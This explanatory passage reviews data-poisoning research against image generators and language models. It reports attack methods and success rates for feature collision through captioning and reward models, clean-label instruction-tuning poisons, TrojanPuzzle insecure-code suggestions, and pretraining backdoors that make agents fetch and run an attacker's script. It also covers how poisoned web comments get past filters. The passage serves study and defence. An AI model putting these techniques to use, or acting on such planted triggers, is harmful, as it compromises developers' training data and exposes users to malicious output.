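An attacker can also target the captioning model directly. Wu and colleagues altered a picture of a statue so that its features in the captioning model matched those of a cat, without changing any pixel value by more than 16 levels out of 255. The model then described a cat, and the generator trained on the statue with that caption. This attack also uses feature collision, but to get a false label past a system that was supposed to correct it.

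This produced the desired caption for 71% to 93% of pictures with three public captioning models, depending on the model and dataset. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three generators on the poisoned pairs. The table compares the resulting success rates with those for unaltered pictures that had false captions.

| Generator | Altered pictures that fooled the captioning model | Unaltered pictures with false captions |
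|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

These rates come from poisoning a very large share of the fine-tuning set, a quarter of its 12,500 pictures, with 125 poisons for each of 25 concepts. With 25 poisons per concept, or 5% of the set, the success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still above 60%. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Stable Diffusion from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned. It gave wrong pictures 97% of the time, but they trained only one such model.

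The poisoned pictures also fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time, although the attacker had no access to the models. Simple changes to the pictures before captioning disrupted most of the poisons until the attacker prepared for those changes. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model worked better but led to worse captions.

Vision-language models can also be poisoned. *Poison Frogs* needed only a one-word label, but an attacker who wants to change what a vision-language model writes about a picture needs convincing text. *Shadowcast* (2024) uses a vision-language model to describe the picture, so that the text matches what a person sees. A language model then rewrites the description to emphasise the concept the attacker wants to promote, which an ordinary caption may barely mention.

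### Poisoning human preferences

Developers often give a generator a final round of training on human preferences. People choose the better of two pictures for a prompt, and the generator learns to make pictures like the ones they chose. *The Alignment Illusion* found this stage in the training of every surveyed generator with a public technical report since August 2025.

Later training on clean preferences may weaken earlier poisoning. Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when the prompt mentioned a joker, and training on clean preferences then gradually reduced the effect. This is one example, and the clean training used many prompts about jokers, which a developer who didn't know about the attack might not include. Still, it gives reason to doubt that success rates measured right after fine-tuning apply to a finished product.

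The same paper moves the attack to the preference stage, using feature collision. The attacker submits two pictures for a prompt that contains a trigger: a good picture with the hidden features of, say, a violent scene, and a visibly worse one. Honest reviewers choose the good picture. A reward model learns to score pictures from such choices, so it learns to score the hidden features higher when the trigger is present. Training the generator to earn high scores then makes it produce the violent content.

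The attack succeeded 96.88% of the time in the best case. The tests included an easier version in which the attacker also chose the preferences, so the best rate alone doesn't show how well the clean-label version works. The clean-label version requires the attacker to know which public image encoder the victim uses and to get pictures into the review process.

### Changing which features occur together

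An attacker may want a generator whose pictures each look normal but are misleading as a group. This matters if someone trains another model on them. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) change how often two features appear together without changing how often each appears overall.

Their main example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as "male" and "high cheekbones". The attacker replaces men who lack high cheekbones with women who lack them, and replaces the same number of women who have high cheekbones with men who have them. Every replacement is a real, unaltered photograph. This table shows the largest possible change.

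| High cheekbones | Male | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 26% | 55% |
| No | Yes | 29% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 32% | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 13% | 42% |

Men still appear in 42% of the photographs, and high cheekbones in 45%. But the correlation between the two features rises from about −0.24 to 0.94, so a model trained on these pictures would learn to associate high cheekbones with men.

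Generators reproduced part of the change. The correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.44 in pictures from a GAN, a generator trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real, and from −0.06 to 0.16 in pictures from a diffusion model. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison. Results for continuous features, such as the average amount of red and green in a picture, were mixed.

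The attack requires far more control of the data than the others in this section. The change in the table involves replacing 58% of the training set. In tests with different shares, the effect on one pair of features was statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. The attacker also has to know the dataset and how its features are distributed. The tests used 64-by-64-pixel images and generators without text prompts, so they are weak evidence about systems like Stable Diffusion.

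Mohus and colleagues describe the attack as very hard to notice, and individual features did keep their usual frequencies. But for the GANs trained on CelebA, a standard measure of picture quality was significantly worse after poisoning, although they state that it was nearly identical. A victim with no clean model to compare against might still miss this. A trusted sample of real photographs would be more useful, because the victim could check whether the same features appear together in them.

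### Which parts of the classifier work carried over?

Of the poisoning methods developed for classifiers, feature collision has carried over best to image generators. Nightshade uses it against the generator's encoder, Wu and colleagues use it against the captioning model's encoder, and *The Alignment Illusion* uses it against the reward model's encoder. The encoder is typically frozen in all three cases, as it was when *Poison Frogs* succeeded every time with a single poison. Attackers have not needed the more complicated methods that researchers developed for classifiers trained from scratch, such as looking ahead through training or matching gradients.

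Attacks on image generators, like those on classifiers, also depend on the encoder. An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder risks losing the feature collision, although Nightshade's transfer results suggest that the loss may be smaller than it was for early attacks on classifiers.

The single-poison result did not carry over to image generators. One poisoned picture could change the label a classifier gave one target because little else in the training data constrained that label. A generator's output for the prompt "dog" depends on every dog picture in its training data, so Nightshade needs dozens or hundreds of poisons and also affects related prompts. In this respect it is closer to a subpopulation attack, with the pictures for one concept as the group.

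## Why do the attacks not carry over directly to language models?

Feature collision works on image generators because images are still grids of numbers that pass through a frozen encoder. Language models work with text, which lacks several properties that the attacks on classifiers depend on. Even so, attackers have poisoned language models with a few hundred examples, mostly by simpler methods.

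A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. During pretraining, it does this on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, just as it is for a classifier's label. Developers then post-train the model, usually starting with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Further stages may train the model on people's preferences between responses or reward it for completing tasks.

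### Text can't change by a shade

To craft a poisoned picture, the attacker repeatedly changes each pixel a little in the direction the gradient gives. Tokens don't allow such small steps. Suppose a model represents three words by the numbers 1, 5 and 9, and the gradient shows that a poison would work better with 5.3 in place of 5. No word has the value 5.3, so the attacker can only keep the same word or jump to 9, and the gradient measured at 5 may not accurately predict the effect of such a large change.

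A short edit can also completely change what a text means to a human reader. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) give the example of inserting the word "no". The pixel limit ε therefore has no simple counterpart in text. Attackers instead try to preserve the meaning by using synonyms or rewriting sentences. Only 15 of the 65 papers in the review deal with clean-label attacks.

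The computation required is another obstacle. MetaPoison differentiates through training steps. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered this infeasible for models with more than 10 billion weights.

Gradient matching can still be adapted to text. *Winter Soldier* gives each position in a poison a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrogate model receives the average of the tokens' numerical representations, weighted by these probabilities. Because this average can change smoothly, the attacker can adjust the probabilities until the poison's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a secret prompt and response. The attacker then samples real tokens from the probabilities.

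The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch on data containing such poisons. The secret prompts and responses were random tokens that never appeared together in the data. With 0.003% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 360 million weights ranked the secret responses far higher than expected by chance, with a p-value as low as 10⁻¹⁴. But the test counts a response token as learned if it is among the model's most likely next tokens, such as the top 20 out of about 49,000. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that the poisons had an effect, but not that the model would usually give the secret response.

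Poisons crafted on one size of model also worked on other sizes, although all the models used the same tokenizer. But the poisons were gibberish, and a standard quality classifier flagged every one. Gradient matching therefore worked on text, but it did not produce the natural-looking poisons that make it useful on images.

### What is a correct label for text?

In image classification, the attacker can supply a picture and leave someone else to label it. In next-token training, the label for each token is the token that follows, so an attacker who writes the text also writes all of its labels. Even a web page that falsely claims frogs are a kind of airplane is correctly labelled in this sense.

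This removes the restriction that made the attack in *Poison Frogs* difficult. An attacker who wants a model to continue a phrase in a certain way can publish the phrase with that continuation, though they may still have to get it past a filter.

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in models that suggest computer code. The attacker wants the model to suggest insecure code, but an automated checker could find such code in the training data and remove it. One attack hides the insecure code in comments, which checkers usually ignore. The paper's TrojanPuzzle attack also leaves out a telltale word. It makes several copies of each poison, fills the gap in each copy with a different random word, and puts the same word in an earlier line. The model learns to copy the word from the earlier line. If that line contains the missing word in a real program, the model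 completes the insecure code.

The researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million weights, then asked the model for ten suggestions per prompt. At least one suggestion was insecure for 41.9% of prompts when the poisons contained the insecure code openly, 41.3% when the code was in comments, and 20.4% with TrojanPuzzle, which leaves out part of the code.

Instruction tuning restores some of the usual meaning of a clean label, because a person can judge whether a response is right for its instruction.

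### Poisoning instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues tried to make language models classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They fine-tuned versions of the T5 model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half the datasets concerned whether a text was favourable, and half whether it was toxic. They poisoned five of the ten datasets. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 other tasks and counted how often the models classified them as positive.

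To choose the poisons, they considered a linear classifier with one weight for each phrase. A training example labelled "positive" raises the weight for "James Bond" in proportion to

n(1 − p)

where n is the number of times the phrase appears and p is the probability the classifier gives to "positive". The best poisons therefore repeat the phrase and seem negative to the model. Wan and colleagues scored existing texts on both properties, using a surrogate language model to estimate p, and picked those with the highest scores. With wrong labels, a poison could be a plainly negative text labelled "positive". With clean labels, it was often a lukewarm but still positive text that mentioned the phrase several times.

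With 100 poisons, about 2% of the training examples, the attack caused the model to misclassify 92.8% of the test texts when the poisons had wrong labels and 55.6% when they had clean labels. With 400 clean-label poisons, the rate rose to 77.6%. Attacks with fewer than 100 poisons were not effective.

Larger models were easier to poison in this way. With 100 wrong-label poisons, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. With clean-label poisons, the smaller model misclassified only 24.8% of the texts.

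This pattern reversed when the attacker's goal was to make the phrase cause failure at any task, such as translation or summarising. Inserting the phrase lowered scores by an average of 36.9 points for the model with 770 million weights and 25 points for one with 11 billion. More varied poisons were also more effective, as in *Poison Frogs*. On new tasks, the phrase lowered a clean model's scores by 8.1 points. The drop was barely larger, at 10.6 points, when 756 poisons were placed in two training tasks, but at least 42.9 points in every run when the same number were spread over 36.

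The attack on positive and negative labels uses a language model as a classifier, so poisoning unsurprisingly carried over well. It is more like a subpopulation attack than like *Poison Frogs*, because it affects every text that mentions a particular name. The attacker may not need to alter any test input, because people already write texts that mention names such as James Bond.

### One pass instead of many

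In the last-layer experiments of *Poison Frogs*, the victim model trained for 100 epochs. A language model, by contrast, usually trains on most of its pretraining text about once, so it has little chance to memorise one unusual document.

Wan and colleagues found that poisons can be much more effective when training repeats them. With 100 wrong-label poisons, the misclassification rate was 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Ordinary accuracy was only 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten, so stopping early could be a partial defence.

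An attacker can make up for the single pass by writing many documents that teach the same behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents are needed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. The attacker wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

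The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 72 models.

They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

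250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, on poisons that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisons the model saw. The attack needed more poisons when many were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison.

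The same pattern held in fine-tuning. A backdoor planted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

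A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

The share of poison matters more when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share s of the training tokens and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to s^a for an exponent a. They prove that if the best weights changed smoothly with the amount of poison, a would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

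The attack by Souly and colleagues is much easier than the one in *Poison Frogs*. Its poisons openly contain the trigger and the unwanted response, and the attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answer to one chosen, unaltered question. The largest model tested was also small compared with the leading models.

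### Does later training remove the poison?

Full fine-tuning made feature collisions much less effective in classifiers. Post-training might likewise remove what an attacker planted in pretraining, especially since developers usually control post-training data more closely.

Souly and colleagues could weaken their backdoors fairly easily. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the attack's success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly taught the model not to answer in German, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not include them.

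They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining to make the model output gibberish survived post-training, but one meant to make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they had planted them by fine-tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website whenever a trigger is present. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

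One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could already be on the victim's computer. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
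|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Unusual characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The backdoor appeared after supervised fine-tuning, once the models had learned the format for using commands, and the later stages barely changed it. The file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that were not in the training data. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

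These poisons were ordinary-looking documents, such as software notes, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Poisons that demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations were much less effective, with success rates of 3.2% and 0% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces a learned pattern of conversation more easily than a learned fact.

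The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, so the 92.7% figure is not comparable with most of the success rates for classifiers. If every prompt carried the same risk, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. The attack also used roughly 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the unusual-character trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish attack would probably not be enough for this one.

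Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about model size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. The poisons were short questions with answers that praised the attacker's choice. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens added to the preference for that company.

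| Weights | After pretraining | After clean instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones kept less of it. The tests used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the last two figures may not differ from zero. Each experiment also used only 40 different poisoned passages, so each one must have appeared thousands of times in the larger training sets.

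Larger models kept more of the backdoor in one experiment but less of the preference in the other, possibly because only the backdoor had a trigger. Clean post-training rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it may not change how the model responds to that trigger. A preference without a trigger affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, which post-training changes directly. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models, behaviours and measures of success.

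### Getting past the filters

Before pretraining, developers extract the text from web pages and discard much of it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment on someone else's website would survive this process. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of the pages with poisoned text. The poisoned text survived extraction on 71.9% of these pages, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for an open language model. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

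At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisons into the training data. Automated commenting could make this feasible, but websites may block it. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents used by Souly and colleagues each contained hundreds of random tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish poisons but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a small, constant number of poisons is enough, may therefore be one of the easiest to stop.

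### Are large models easier to poison, or was the attack easier?

Research on classifiers may have made large models seem harder to poison than they are. Attacks on classifiers often altered 0.05% to 1% of the training data. If poisoning a language model trained on 260 billion tokens required altering even 0.05% of its data, the attacker would need 130 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000. In some experiments, larger models were also more vulnerable.

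Another explanation is that the classifier researchers were studying a different, subtler attack. In *Poison Frogs*, the attacker could not use false labels or a trigger, and the poisons had to look ordinary. A fairer comparison for the 250 gibberish documents is the wrong-label backdoor that Turner and colleagues planted in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 75 images. By that count, the language models were no easier to poison, and the poisons were a tiny percentage of the training data because the training sets were far larger.

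The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, although the first is right that a percentage can greatly overstate how many poisons an attacker needs. Wan and colleagues came closest to a clean-label attack like *Poison Frogs*. Their poisons were readable and correctly labelled, and the trigger was a phrase that people ordinarily use. But the attack affected every text containing the phrase, and poisons made up about 2% of the data. *Winter Soldier* taught models responses that were absent from the training data, but only to nonsense prompts and with poisons that were easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues changed answers to ordinary questions, but their poisons openly stated the desired answers.
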